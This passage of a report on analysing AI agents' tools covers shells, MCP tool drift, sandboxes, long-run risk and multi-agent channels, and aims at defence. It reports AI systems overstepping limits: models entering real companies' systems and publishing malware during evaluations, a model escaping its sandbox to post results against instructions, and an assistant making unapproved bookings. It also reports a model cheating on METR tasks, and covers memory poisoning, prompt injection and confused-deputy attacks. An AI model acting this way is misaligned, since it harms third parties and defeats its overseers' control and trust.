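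Suppose the shop adds a tool that pays a customer $10 as an apology, always to the card used for the order. The agent supplies only an order number. The analyst asks when the payment would be wrong and how often the agent could repeat it, and little else remains to check. The other tools in this table also take up one line each:

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What the analyst still has to find out |
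|---|---|---|
| $10 apology payment | An order number | When and how often the agent could pay wrongly |
| Shell, which runs typed commands | A program | Everything that the user account can read, change, run or contact |
| Browser | Web addresses, clicks and text | Everything that each website lets a visitor or account holder do |
| Whole computer | Mouse movements and keystrokes | Everything in the two rows above, plus every installed application |

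A shell is hard to assess because a command's text determines what kind of action it is. A command might list files, delete them or install another program. The difficulty doesn't come from the number of possible commands, although a command of 200 characters, drawn from the 95 on an ordinary English keyboard, can take more than 10³⁹⁵ forms. An email can also take a vast number of forms, but every one of them sends text to someone.

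Reading each command before it runs gives limited protection. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will do something such as delete a file. Many short scripts are easy to understand, but a script can download more code when it runs, and the person who approved the script has not seen that code.

A browser takes simpler arguments, and their effect depends on the website. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has only about two million places to click, but the same click might enlarge a photograph on one page and close an account on another. The agent's possible actions therefore depend on every site it can open and every account it can use there, and the sites' owners can change those actions at any time.

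Tool descriptions seldom narrow down what an open-ended tool can do. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found that only 7 per cent had descriptions with security restrictions, warnings about misuse or limits on access. Analysts will also meet open-ended tools often, since general-purpose tools made up 45 per cent of the downloads Stein counted.

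### How a list goes out of date

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the caller choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses this case to show how an update can give an agent more power without breaking any old calls. If a company had approved certain commands assuming that a particular shell would interpret them, its rule would no longer control what could run.

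That developer was probably just adding a feature. In a "rug pull", users come to trust a server that later turns harmful. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms, such as changing tool descriptions after a security review or redirecting a connection to an attacker's server. A server can also turn harmful without its developer's knowledge if an attacker compromises other software it uses.

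Updates often add new tools. Ameur and colleagues compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 public servers and found 907 tools that the earlier release in the pair did not have. A website can add a function without a release. If the supplier assistant uses the company's mail through a browser, and the mail provider adds a button for sharing attachments by public link, the assistant can press it that day.

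Agents also write their own tools. A programming agent can save a script and run it again later, while the inventory still lists only a shell. Stein points out that if agents write reliable tools as they need them, fewer tools may appear in public collections, so a count of public tools could fall even as agents become more capable.

A saved script adds nothing to the action space if it runs in the same environment and under the same credentials as the agent, because the agent could already have done everything the script does. But if a colleague runs the script on her own computer, it works with her login and can reach files that the agent could not. The inventory should therefore include the folder where the agent saves scripts and the people and programs that run them.

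### How often tools change

Published rates of tool change look inconsistent because researchers counted different things. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 per cent.

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network addresses between versions. 40.6 per cent of the servers had at least one silent change, which Kraishan defines as a change in a server's meaning or destination while its identifiers stay the same.

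That second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a rewritten description. The registry's descriptions are at most 100 characters long, so many of the changes may be better wording. It is more worrying that 370 servers, or 4.2 per cent, moved a network address to a different host under the same registered name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry gives users no way to tell a routine move from a hostile one. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures don't measure how often the tools themselves changed.

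Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days and found much slower change. Only 11.9 per cent of entries changed in any way within 30 days, and 3.3 per cent changed their description. The two studies look further apart than they are because Kraishan's 51.1 per cent leaves out servers with a single version. The 4,547 servers that changed in Kraishan's study are about 21 per cent of the whole registry, close to Bharti's 19.1 per cent after 89 days, although Bharti's figure covers a shorter period and also counts changes of version number.

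Bharti's data also show why a daily rate is a poor guide. About 1.47 per cent of entries changed on a typical day. If a different set of servers changed each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

The measured share was a third of that because the same servers kept changing. The most active 5 per cent of servers accounted for 61 per cent of all changes, and three-quarters of the servers that Bharti observed for long enough never changed.

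### How often a change matters

Ameur and colleagues come closest to measuring changes that affect security. In their sample, tools' input formats changed 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, meaning that every old call still worked. But 412 of the 580 let the agent supply something new, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data, whose account it uses or how it runs. For example, one server gained an argument for a web address where it would send results.

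The 76 cases show that such changes happen, but not how often they happen across MCP servers in general. The researchers chose popular servers and judged for themselves which arguments mattered. Their automatic check flagged 84 cases, 62 of them from just two servers and none from the official reference servers. The researchers then removed the check's errors and added ten cases it had missed.

A changed tool can also cause mistakes without giving anyone more power. Liu and colleagues had a language model edit 123 servers in ways that resembled real updates, then gave agents the same tasks as before. Task performance fell by 13.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

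Users may not learn that a tool has changed. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products in September 2026, including VS Code, Claude Code and software kits for building agents. Six did not ask the user to approve a tool again when its input format widened, and the researchers could not determine the behaviour of the other two, Claude Desktop and Cursor. VS Code ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval survives any change that keeps the name.

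### When the boundary was not where people thought

An inventory can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The test machines could reach the live internet, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, believed they could not, and the prompt contained the same error.

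Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all:

- **A company with the same name as the fictional target.** In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained the company's credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **A security company.** Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. In about an hour it ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to this company, and the model used credentials from there to go further.
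- **A company that the model found by searching.** An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

There were only six such runs among 141,006, so someone checking a sample of the logs could easily have missed the mistake. Trying to open an outside website from one of the affected machines would have revealed it immediately.

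The models' judgement was not a dependable substitute for a boundary. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

Knowing what an agent can reach isn't enough either. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

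The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites an ABC News report of a more ordinary case, in which an assistant that booked gym classes made changes in the gym's booking system that its user had not approved and reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

An analyst would probably have listed "book a class" and "cancel a booking" and assumed the gym's system enforced the booking period and protected other customers' places. The assistant was able to go beyond both limits. The harm was small, but it fell on someone who had never agreed to deal with an agent. The directorate's notice relies on the news report and doesn't explain whether the gym's system or the user's instructions were more to blame.

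### Bounding the environment

An analyst who can't list an agent's commands can list what those commands could reach. Let *R* be everything that a sandbox allows a program to read, change or contact. If the sandbox works, then

effects(*x*) ⊆ *R* for every command *x*

so the analyst has to examine only *R*. The refund agent's Python container is a good example. A script there can use the data in its own text, 30 seconds of computing time and some temporary storage, and it can return a result to the model. That is a short list, and it covers all 10³⁹⁵ possible scripts of 200 characters as well as the longer ones. The returned result still needs attention, because it could be wrong or contain an instruction copied from a ticket.

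The sandbox moves the problem of enumeration from the commands to the sandbox's connections, each of which may lead to others. A programming agent often needs to download packages from a public registry. If its sandbox also allows uploads, its effects can reach any computer that installs packages from that registry, as they reached the 15 systems in Anthropic's case. The analyst has to follow each connection until it reaches a system that passes nothing on to others.

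A list of connections is also only as good as the configuration it describes. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners who test its models with reduced safeguards to:

- run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, with a connection only to the model itself;
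- verify this configuration before every evaluation;
- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision;
- confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents often look elsewhere when their target is unavailable;
- state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

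Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in the prompt rather than "You do not have internet access". If the configuration is wrong and the model does have access, the first sentence still applies, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise.

Sandboxes also fail in less visible ways. Anthropic checked its internal tests and found several configuration errors that models had used, although none led to damage outside the sandbox. The software that enforces a sandbox can also have unknown flaws, as OpenAI learned in July 2026 when its models left a sealed test environment. An agent may therefore be able to reach more than the *R* that an analyst reads from the settings, so a company that tests dangerous abilities needs a second barrier outside the first.

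This approach suits a shell much better than a browser. A shell can do useful work with no network, but a booking assistant has to reach the booking site. A company can limit a browser to certain sites and give it an account with few rights, but each site's owner decides what that account can do. Restricting the assistant to the gym's website would not have protected the other customer. A tool from the gym that could only book a class for the account holder would be safer than a browser, provided the gym's server enforced that limit.

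### Refusing whatever is not on the list

A harness that refuses by default runs only the tools and arguments that someone has approved. The 907 added tools would then have remained unavailable until a person examined them. A rule that forbids particular tools is weaker because it would have allowed all 907.

The approved list has to contain more than names. In 129 of the 580 compatible changes, a tool began to accept arguments that its definition doesn't name, so nobody could have written a rule about them in advance. Ameur and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and the server and checks each call against the input format the user approved. The check added about half a millisecond per call. If an update lets a tool accept something new, the program can withdraw the whole tool until the user approves the new version. After the Desktop Commander update, that rule would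 have blocked the old calls as well as the new shell argument.

Refusing any command that is not on an approved list does little to restrict a shell, because approving "python" allows every Python program. Approving only complete, fixed commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, does restrict the agent, but it also limits the agent to actions its developer foresaw. Even a fixed command can have a different effect if the agent is allowed to edit the files that the command runs.

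### Pinning versions

Pinning means recording the approved version of a tool and refusing any other until someone approves it. It is hard to decide which changes should require new approval. Ameur and colleagues counted the approval requests that four rules would have produced for existing tools in their sample, which covered 39 servers and 21 months.

| The user has to approve again when... | Requests | Changes that need no approval |
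|---|---|---|
| anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | Behaviour that changes behind the same definition |
| the input format changes | 1,197 | The same, plus new descriptions |
| the tool may accept something new | 645 | The same, plus tighter input formats |
| an old call may stop working | 617 | The 412 cases in which the tool accepted something new |

The researchers devised the third rule. It produces only 28 more requests than the fourth and catches all 412 cases, but it does not cover new descriptions, which is a serious gap when a description can carry a prompt injection. A company could use the third rule for input formats and have software scan new descriptions for instructions, though the scan would miss some. Even 645 requests is about 17 per server, which adds to approval fatigue.

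None of the four rules detects a change in a tool's behavior if its definition stays the same. A company can pin the code and dependencies of a server that runs on its own computers, but not those of a server that someone else runs. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent identical test calls to tools on 16 servers for 77 days. Seven tools' answers changed, although every server's recorded version stayed the same. Answers can change for harmless reasons, such as new data.

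Pinning also keeps old faults in place. If an update fixes a security hole, a company that takes a month to approve it runs the faulty version for that month. The company therefore has to review updates promptly, and should review security fixes first.

### When to repeat the analysis

Repeating the whole analysis after every update would be too much work for most organisations. A written list of triggers limits the work to the entries that a change affects:

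| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool or argument | Its inventory entry, the four STPA questions and every path through it |
| A new description | The search for hidden instructions, and tests of when the agent chooses the tool |
| A new network address or owner | The entries for who receives data and who can undo an action |
| A wider credential or a new sandbox connection | The list of everything the agent can reach, and the tests of its limits |
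| A new model or harness | Tests of the agent's behaviour and of controls that the harness enforces |
| A script that the agent saves for later use | A check of who runs it, and under which login |

For servers run by others, a company can store a hash of each tool's definition, which is a short code computed from the text. If the text changes, the hash changes too. Software can compare new hashes with the stored ones every day and alert the analyst to any difference. Bharti recommends this for registry descriptions, along with a periodic check of the whole collection.

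Rechecking the servers that changed most in the past works less well. An auditor who rechecked 5 per cent of the servers this way would find only about 20 per cent of those already in the registry whose descriptions later changed, because most of them had not changed before.

A company with few servers can still expect to review changes regularly. If it uses 12 servers and each has an independent 11.9 per cent chance of a changed registry entry in a month, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.881¹², or about 78 per cent. The chance of at least one changed description is about 33 per cent. Many of these changes will take a minute to dismiss.

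Research is of limited help in choosing between these defences. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 published claims that a particular safeguard works against a particular attack. Researchers had tested only 278 of them, and strong protection was uncommon. A company that relies on a sandbox or a pinned version should therefore test it against its own tools, and retest it after each change listed in the table.

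## Risks that build up over long tasks

The refund agent finishes a typical ticket in six calls, so a list of its possible actions made when the ticket arrives is still accurate when the ticket closes. An agent that works for hours or days can make its own list outdated, even if no provider changes a tool, because it creates files, logins and notes as it works. The systems around it also keep changing.

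### A weekend of permitted steps

Suppose the kitchen shop is moving its order database to a new provider. On Friday an employee gives the job to an agent, on condition that no order is lost. The website stays open all weekend and takes about 50 orders an hour. The agent spends Saturday adapting the website's software. Its five important steps each have a rule that allows them:

| Time | Step | Rule |
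|---|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | Creates a login for the script that will copy the orders | It may create logins with no more rights than its own |
| Friday, 11 p.m. | Finishes copying, counts 212,000 orders in each database and saves the note "copy verified" | It may read the old database and write to the new one |
| Sunday, 10 a.m. | Connects the website to the new database | It may do this once it has verified a copy |
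| Sunday, 11 a.m. | Deletes the old database, which goes to a recycle bin for 30 days | It may delete a database that the website no longer uses |
| Sunday, noon | Empties the recycle bin | It may do this when storage is nearly full |

Customers kept ordering for 35 hours after the count, and those orders reached only the old database. At 50 orders an hour, the shop lost 1,750 orders, although the agent broke none of the rules in the table.

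The set of available actions grew on Friday evening, when the agent created the login. An analyst who lists only *A*(*s*₀), the actions available at the start, misses whatever becomes possible later. The full list for a run of *n* steps is

*A*(*s*₀) ∪ *A*(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ *A*(*s*ₙ)

which includes everything the agent could do at any point. The login also outlasts the job. On Monday, anyone who finds it in the script can still read every order.

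An action's consequences can also change during a run. The shop could have restored the old database at 11.30 on Sunday but not at 12.30, so an inventory entry reading "reversible within 30 days" became false.

The count was correct on Friday night, and the agent relied on it 36 hours later. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. It can happen within a fraction of a second, but a long run gives the facts more time to change. The error was harder to notice because the agent didn't record the time of the check in its note, and it based every later plan on that note.

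The employee's condition could also have dropped out of the model's prompt. If the conversation exceeded its length limit on Saturday, the harness might have replaced it with a summary that kept the remaining tasks and omitted "no order may be lost". A model can also stop following an instruction that is still in its prompt. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training them on this helped.

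### The arithmetic of repeated risk

If each step has the same probability *p* of a harmful error, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one error in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each step independently carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, over 200 steps, and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, over 2,000. To keep the risk over 2,000 steps to 5 per cent, the agent could average only about one harmful error in 39,000 steps.

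In practice, errors within a run are correlated, because its steps share a model, a prompt and often the same mistaken note. Whole attempts at the same task are correlated too. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has each agent try every task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a separate coin toss, only about 3 per cent of the tasks would have produced six identical results.

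The effect of correlation depends on where it comes from:

| Pattern of errors | At least one in 200 steps | At least one in 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, at 0.1% per step | 18% | 86% |
| One run in ten starts from a false note and has a 1% error rate per step; the others have none | 9% | 10% |
| 0.1% per step for the first 200 steps, then 0.2% as mistakes accumulate | 18% | 98% |

The second row has the same average error rate as the first, but the errors are concentrated in a few runs. Fewer runs go wrong, but those that do have about 20 errors in 2,000 steps instead of two. If all the runs load the same false note, they may also go wrong on the same day. In the third row, a company that measured the error rate on short tasks would underestimate the risk of long ones.

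It is therefore better to test at full length and count the runs with at least one harmful error. Such tests are expensive, and a small number of them provides little evidence of safety. After 50 independent runs without harm, the true rate of harmful runs could still be about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### The length of tasks agents can complete

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. For each model, it fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success.

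METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the human completion times for some of them are guesses. On 8 May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

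The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. METR says that when agents complete a task, they typically do so several times faster than people. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so someone who knows the project might need much less time. METR draws most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives them clear instructions and automatic scoring. It expects horizons to vary greatly in other work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

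Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Risk analysts can also use those runs as a record of actions the test's designers had not meant to make available.

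Doublings of the horizon also do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

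METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. In the title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

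Agents do less well on actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. METR's tasks and OpenAI's differ in too many ways to show how large the overestimate is, but a company planning a long run should give more weight to results from work like its own.

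None of these figures measures safety. An agent that stops and says it can't finish counts as a failure, and so does one that leaves a database half moved. The figures do suggest how long the jobs people give agents will soon be, and so how many steps an analyst has to consider.

### The pause at OpenAI

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI reported that its staff had begun using a model built to work alone for very long periods. Although the company limited and monitored this use, the model behaved in ways that the tests before deployment had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access.

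One cause was the model's persistence. It often kept looking for a way past a restriction, where earlier models usually stopped. In one case it was instructed to post its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them publicly. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's instructions. In another case it got round a control that checked each action separately. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

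Before restoring limited access, the company turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to follow its instructions for longer, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed. This is useful evidence that whole-run monitoring can catch known kinds of failure, but OpenAI gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or run lengths. It also tested the safeguards on incidents like those it had used to design them, so they may work less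 well on new kinds of failure.

### Tests of poisoned memory

Chu summarises MINJA, a 2025 experiment on memory poisoning in which the attacker had no direct access to an agent's memory and could only send the agent ordinary queries. The attack planted its entries 98.2 per cent of the time. That figure counts entries stored, so the share of later tasks that go wrong could be much lower. In separate work that Chu cites, Xu and colleagues found that planted entries could change which steps an agent took in later tasks.

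These experiments give little evidence of how often this would happen over weeks of normal use, when an agent also adds correct notes and people sometimes delete old ones. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that build up across sessions. *A Security Analysis of Long-Horizon Agentic AI Systems* (Almalki and Masud, 2026) reviewed 20 papers and likewise found few methods for measuring how long an attack persists.

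A company can run its own small test by planting a harmless false note, such as a wrong office address, and giving the agent a week of ordinary tasks in a test environment. It then records how many tasks use the address and when the agent or a person corrects it. Repeating the test with the note planted at different points would show whether early errors do more damage than late ones.

### Judging sequences of actions

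If harm comes from a series of permitted steps, a regulator could try to judge the series directly. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes this for agents that might cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. His argument runs as follows:

1. People design an agent's action space, so they can leave out actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon.
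2. A long series of the remaining actions could still bring the world into a dangerous state.
3. Nobody can define or observe all the states that might lead to a catastrophe, but the agent's actions are observable.
4. Regulators should therefore judge the sequence of actions, whatever state the world was in when it began.

In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* steps alone once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 steps carry very low risk. It must then consult a person. The developer would submit a description of the permitted actions, the limit *T* and the evidence from shorter sequences. Osogami offers this as a baseline for further research and doesn't claim that it solves the problem.

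The proposal depends on the claim that the action space is "well-defined at development". This is true of a tool that can only pay a customer $10, but not of an agent that can create logins or call a tool that adds other tools, because the actions available to it later depend on what it has already done. A developer could describe the rule for creating logins in advance, but would not know which systems a particular login will open. Osogami partly accepts this consequence, and considers an agent unfit for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to make the individual actions safe. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out most programming agents with a shell, except perhaps those in a tight sandbox.

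A second difficulty, which Osogami recognises, is that whether an action is acceptable often depends on context. In the weekend example, the same five steps would have been harmless if the website had been closed, since no orders would have arrived after the count. Osogami requires that a sequence be safe from any normal starting state, which would forbid the move even with the website closed. He adds that the starting state may matter little in practice, because some systems settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they begin. He concedes that real environments rarely have this property, and an environment that allows permanent deletion clearly doesn't.

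Experiments also suggest that context matters a great deal. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) took 157 records of agents at work, cut each off at a critical decision and had 20 models choose the next action. The researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time, keeping the goal and tools as similar as possible, which gave 1,249 test cases. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3 per cent of the previously safe cases became unsafe. Some might have changed on a repeat anyway, because models don't always give the same answer. The study also can't show how risk grows during a run, because each test covers a single decision. Still, a rule based only on actions would miss this kind of difference.

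The move from *T* − 1 to *T* is the weakest part of the proposal. Starting from Friday's position, no four steps that the rules allow could permanently lose an order, because the deleted database would still be in the recycle bin, but the fifth step loses 1,750 orders. Even perfect evidence about four steps would not have predicted this loss, and real evidence would be far from perfect, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly to test them all.

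Consulting a person after four steps might not help either. On Sunday at 11 a.m. the employee would see a working website and could reasonably let the agent continue. The step count would restart at zero, but the old database would still be in the bin, and one more step would delete it permanently.

The length of a sequence also depends on what counts as a step. One shell command can run a script that makes 1,000 changes. Osogami sensibly suggests counting only actions with tangible effects outside the agent, but the harness could count these only by monitoring what the script does. He also suggests that agents could count their own actions and stop at the limit. A counter in the harness would be safer, for the same reason that any rule is safer outside the model.

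### Controls during the run

A cap on steps is still useful because it stops an agent that is stuck or has found a way to keep trying, but by itself it does little about accumulated risk. Ten runs of 200 steps together have the same 86 per cent chance of a harmful error as one run of 2,000, if errors are independent and nothing between the runs corrects them. Caps work better when they limit the total effect, such as the number of records an agent may delete in a weekend.

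Checkpoints can correct errors between stretches of work. If reviews caught and reversed 80 per cent of harmful errors, the effective rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent per step, and the risk over 2,000 steps would fall from 86 to about 33 per cent. This assumes that the errors can be reversed, so the most valuable checkpoint comes just before an action that nobody can undo, which in the shop's case is emptying the recycle bin. The reviewer should see everything that has changed since Friday, because a request to free storage looks routine by itself. A comparison of the two databases would show 1,750 orders that exist only in the old one.

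The agent could also repeat the comparison itself, but another order might arrive between the check and the deletion. Making the check part of the deletion is safer. The database service could stop accepting new orders, confirm that the new database contains every existing order, and only then carry out the deletion, which would no longer depend on the note from Friday.

Expiring credentials limit what an agent accumulates. The copying script needed its login for five hours, so the login could have expired at midnight on Friday. The service has to check the expiry at each use, and the agent must not be able to renew the login without a new decision. However, expiry doesn't remove files that the agent has already copied, and a login that expires halfway through a transfer can leave the data split between two systems. Before choosing the expiry time, the analyst should therefore ask STPA's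 question about stopping too soon.

The harness can also repeat the inventory during the run. After each new login, tool, saved script or network connection, it would list what the agent can now reach and compare this with the approved list. A check every few hours would catch changes made by other people. Software can do most of this with little overhead, and it would have reported the script's login on Friday evening. But a repeated inventory misses the same kinds of things as the first one, and it would not have saved the orders, because losing them involved no new action.

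To catch that loss, the shop would have to monitor the state of its data as well as the agent's actions. Osogami is probably right that nobody can specify every state that might lead to a global catastrophe, but ordinary losses are often easier to define. Here the hazard is "an order exists only in a database that the website no longer uses", and a program could check for it every minute. That check would have raised an alarm at 10 a.m. on Sunday, two hours before the orders were permanently lost.

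## Systems of several agents

Suppose the kitchen shop adds two more agents. A records agent reads customers' orders and addresses to prepare sales reports, but has no email, web access or other way to send data out of the company. A supplier agent emails manufacturers and reads their websites, but can't open the customer database. An analyst who applies Willison's three conditions to each agent separately would pass both, because the records agent can't send data out and the supplier agent can't access private data.

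The shop then lets the two agents message each other, so the supplier agent can ask how many kettles customers returned last month. This adds one harmless-looking entry to each agent's list, "send a message to the other agent". But if a manufacturer's web page contained an instruction to ask for customers' addresses and email them to a stranger, the two agents could now carry it out together.

Let *D*ᵢ be the private data that agent *i* can read and *C*ᵢ the outward channels it can use. Separate lists cover only the combinations within each agent:

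(*D*₁ × *C*₁) ∪ (*D*₂ × *C*₂) ∪ … ∪ (*D*ₙ × *C*ₙ)

A list for the system has to cover every *D*ᵢ × *C*ⱼ for which data can travel from agent *i* to agent *j*. For the shop, *C*₁ and *D*₂ are both empty, so the separate lists contain no routes for theft. The message channel adds the two routes in *D*₁ × *C*₂, by which customer records can leave in an email or inside a web address.

Each of *n* agents can send messages to *n* − 1 others, so the number of possible directed channels is

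*n*(*n* − 1)

If every pair of agents has a channel in each direction, two agents have two channels and ten have 90. An eleventh agent would add 20 more. The analyst has to count the two directions separately because their risks differ. Messages to the records agent can contain a stranger's instructions, and messages from it can contain customers' data.

Sending all messages through one of the ten agents, the coordinator, cuts the number of channels from 90 to 18. Data can still travel from any agent to any other if the coordinator forwards whatever it receives. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fixing the weaknesses of single agents can't remove such risks.

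### Listing the whole system

The analyst can build the system's list from the separate inventories in six steps:

1. **List the agents.** Count each running copy, because two copies of one design can hold different data.
2. **List delegation rights.** Record which agents can give work to others or create new agents, and under whose credentials the new agents run.
3. **List the messages.** For each ordered pair of agents, record whether one can write to the other, directly or through a coordinator, and whether the message is free text or a set of fields.
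4. **List shared memory.** Include every note, file, calendar and codebase that one agent can change and another can read.
5. **List shared resources.** Include accounts, spending limits, software stores and any other service that several agents use.
6. **Trace data and authority across these connections,** using the graph from the analysis of a single agent, with one context for each agent.

The fourth and fifth steps may reveal more than the third. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute found that few of the companies they consulted for their 2026 report deliberately connect their agents. Agents that work for different employees can still affect each other through a shared document or calendar. If ten agents can all read and change one folder, it connects all 90 ordered pairs of agents, even if none has a messaging tool.

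Suppose the shop also puts a triage agent in front of its refund agent, to read tickets and pass on the claims. The system's list would then include these connections:

| Connection | What passes | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier agent to records agent | Questions in free text | A stranger's web page can put questions to the customer database |
| Records agent to supplier agent | Answers | Customer data can leave by email or in a web address |
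| Triage agent to refund agent | Refund claims | A customer's text can lead to a payment |
| One daily budget for model use | Nothing directly | One busy agent can stop the other three |

The number of agents may not be fixed either. If an agent can create five helpers, and those helpers and their own helpers can each create five more, one agent can become 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, with 24,180 possible one-way channels between them. An analyst can't review these individually, so the list should record the rule for creating helpers and the largest number of helpers it allows.

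### Authority that passes between agents

The triage agent isn't authorized to pay refunds, but it can ask an agent that is. Suppose a customer writes in a ticket that the manager has approved a $90 refund. The triage agent passes this on as "approved refund, $90", and the refund agent pays it using its own credential. Security engineers call the refund agent a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The shop's refund service would block this payment if the warehouse had recorded no return, but a service that checked only the refund agent's credential would accept it.

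Confused deputies also occur in ordinary software. Reid and colleagues think language models are particularly prone to it because developers don't generally train them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. In a variant of the problem, an agent that lacks a permission creates a helper that has it.

A simple defence would let the receiving agent use only the permissions that it shares with the agent making the request. With *P* for a set of permissions, the rule is

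*P*(request) = *P*(requester) ∩ *P*(receiver)

This would prevent the false refund, but it would also block every valid one, because the triage agent has no permission to pay anyone. The shop needs scoped delegation, in which a request carries its own narrow permission. Ordinary software could check the order and issue a permit to refund up to $40 on that order before midnight. The refund service would check the permit when it pays, and neither agent could create or enlarge a permit.

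When an agent acts on an outdated permission, the result is harder to undo if another company is involved. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer can't reverse the deal on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

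Delegated work can also continue after the agent that assigned it has stopped. If the shop shuts down a coordinator but not its helpers, the helpers may keep running with nobody responsible for them. Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass the shutdown signal to its helpers, and that every helper have a time limit in case the signal fails.

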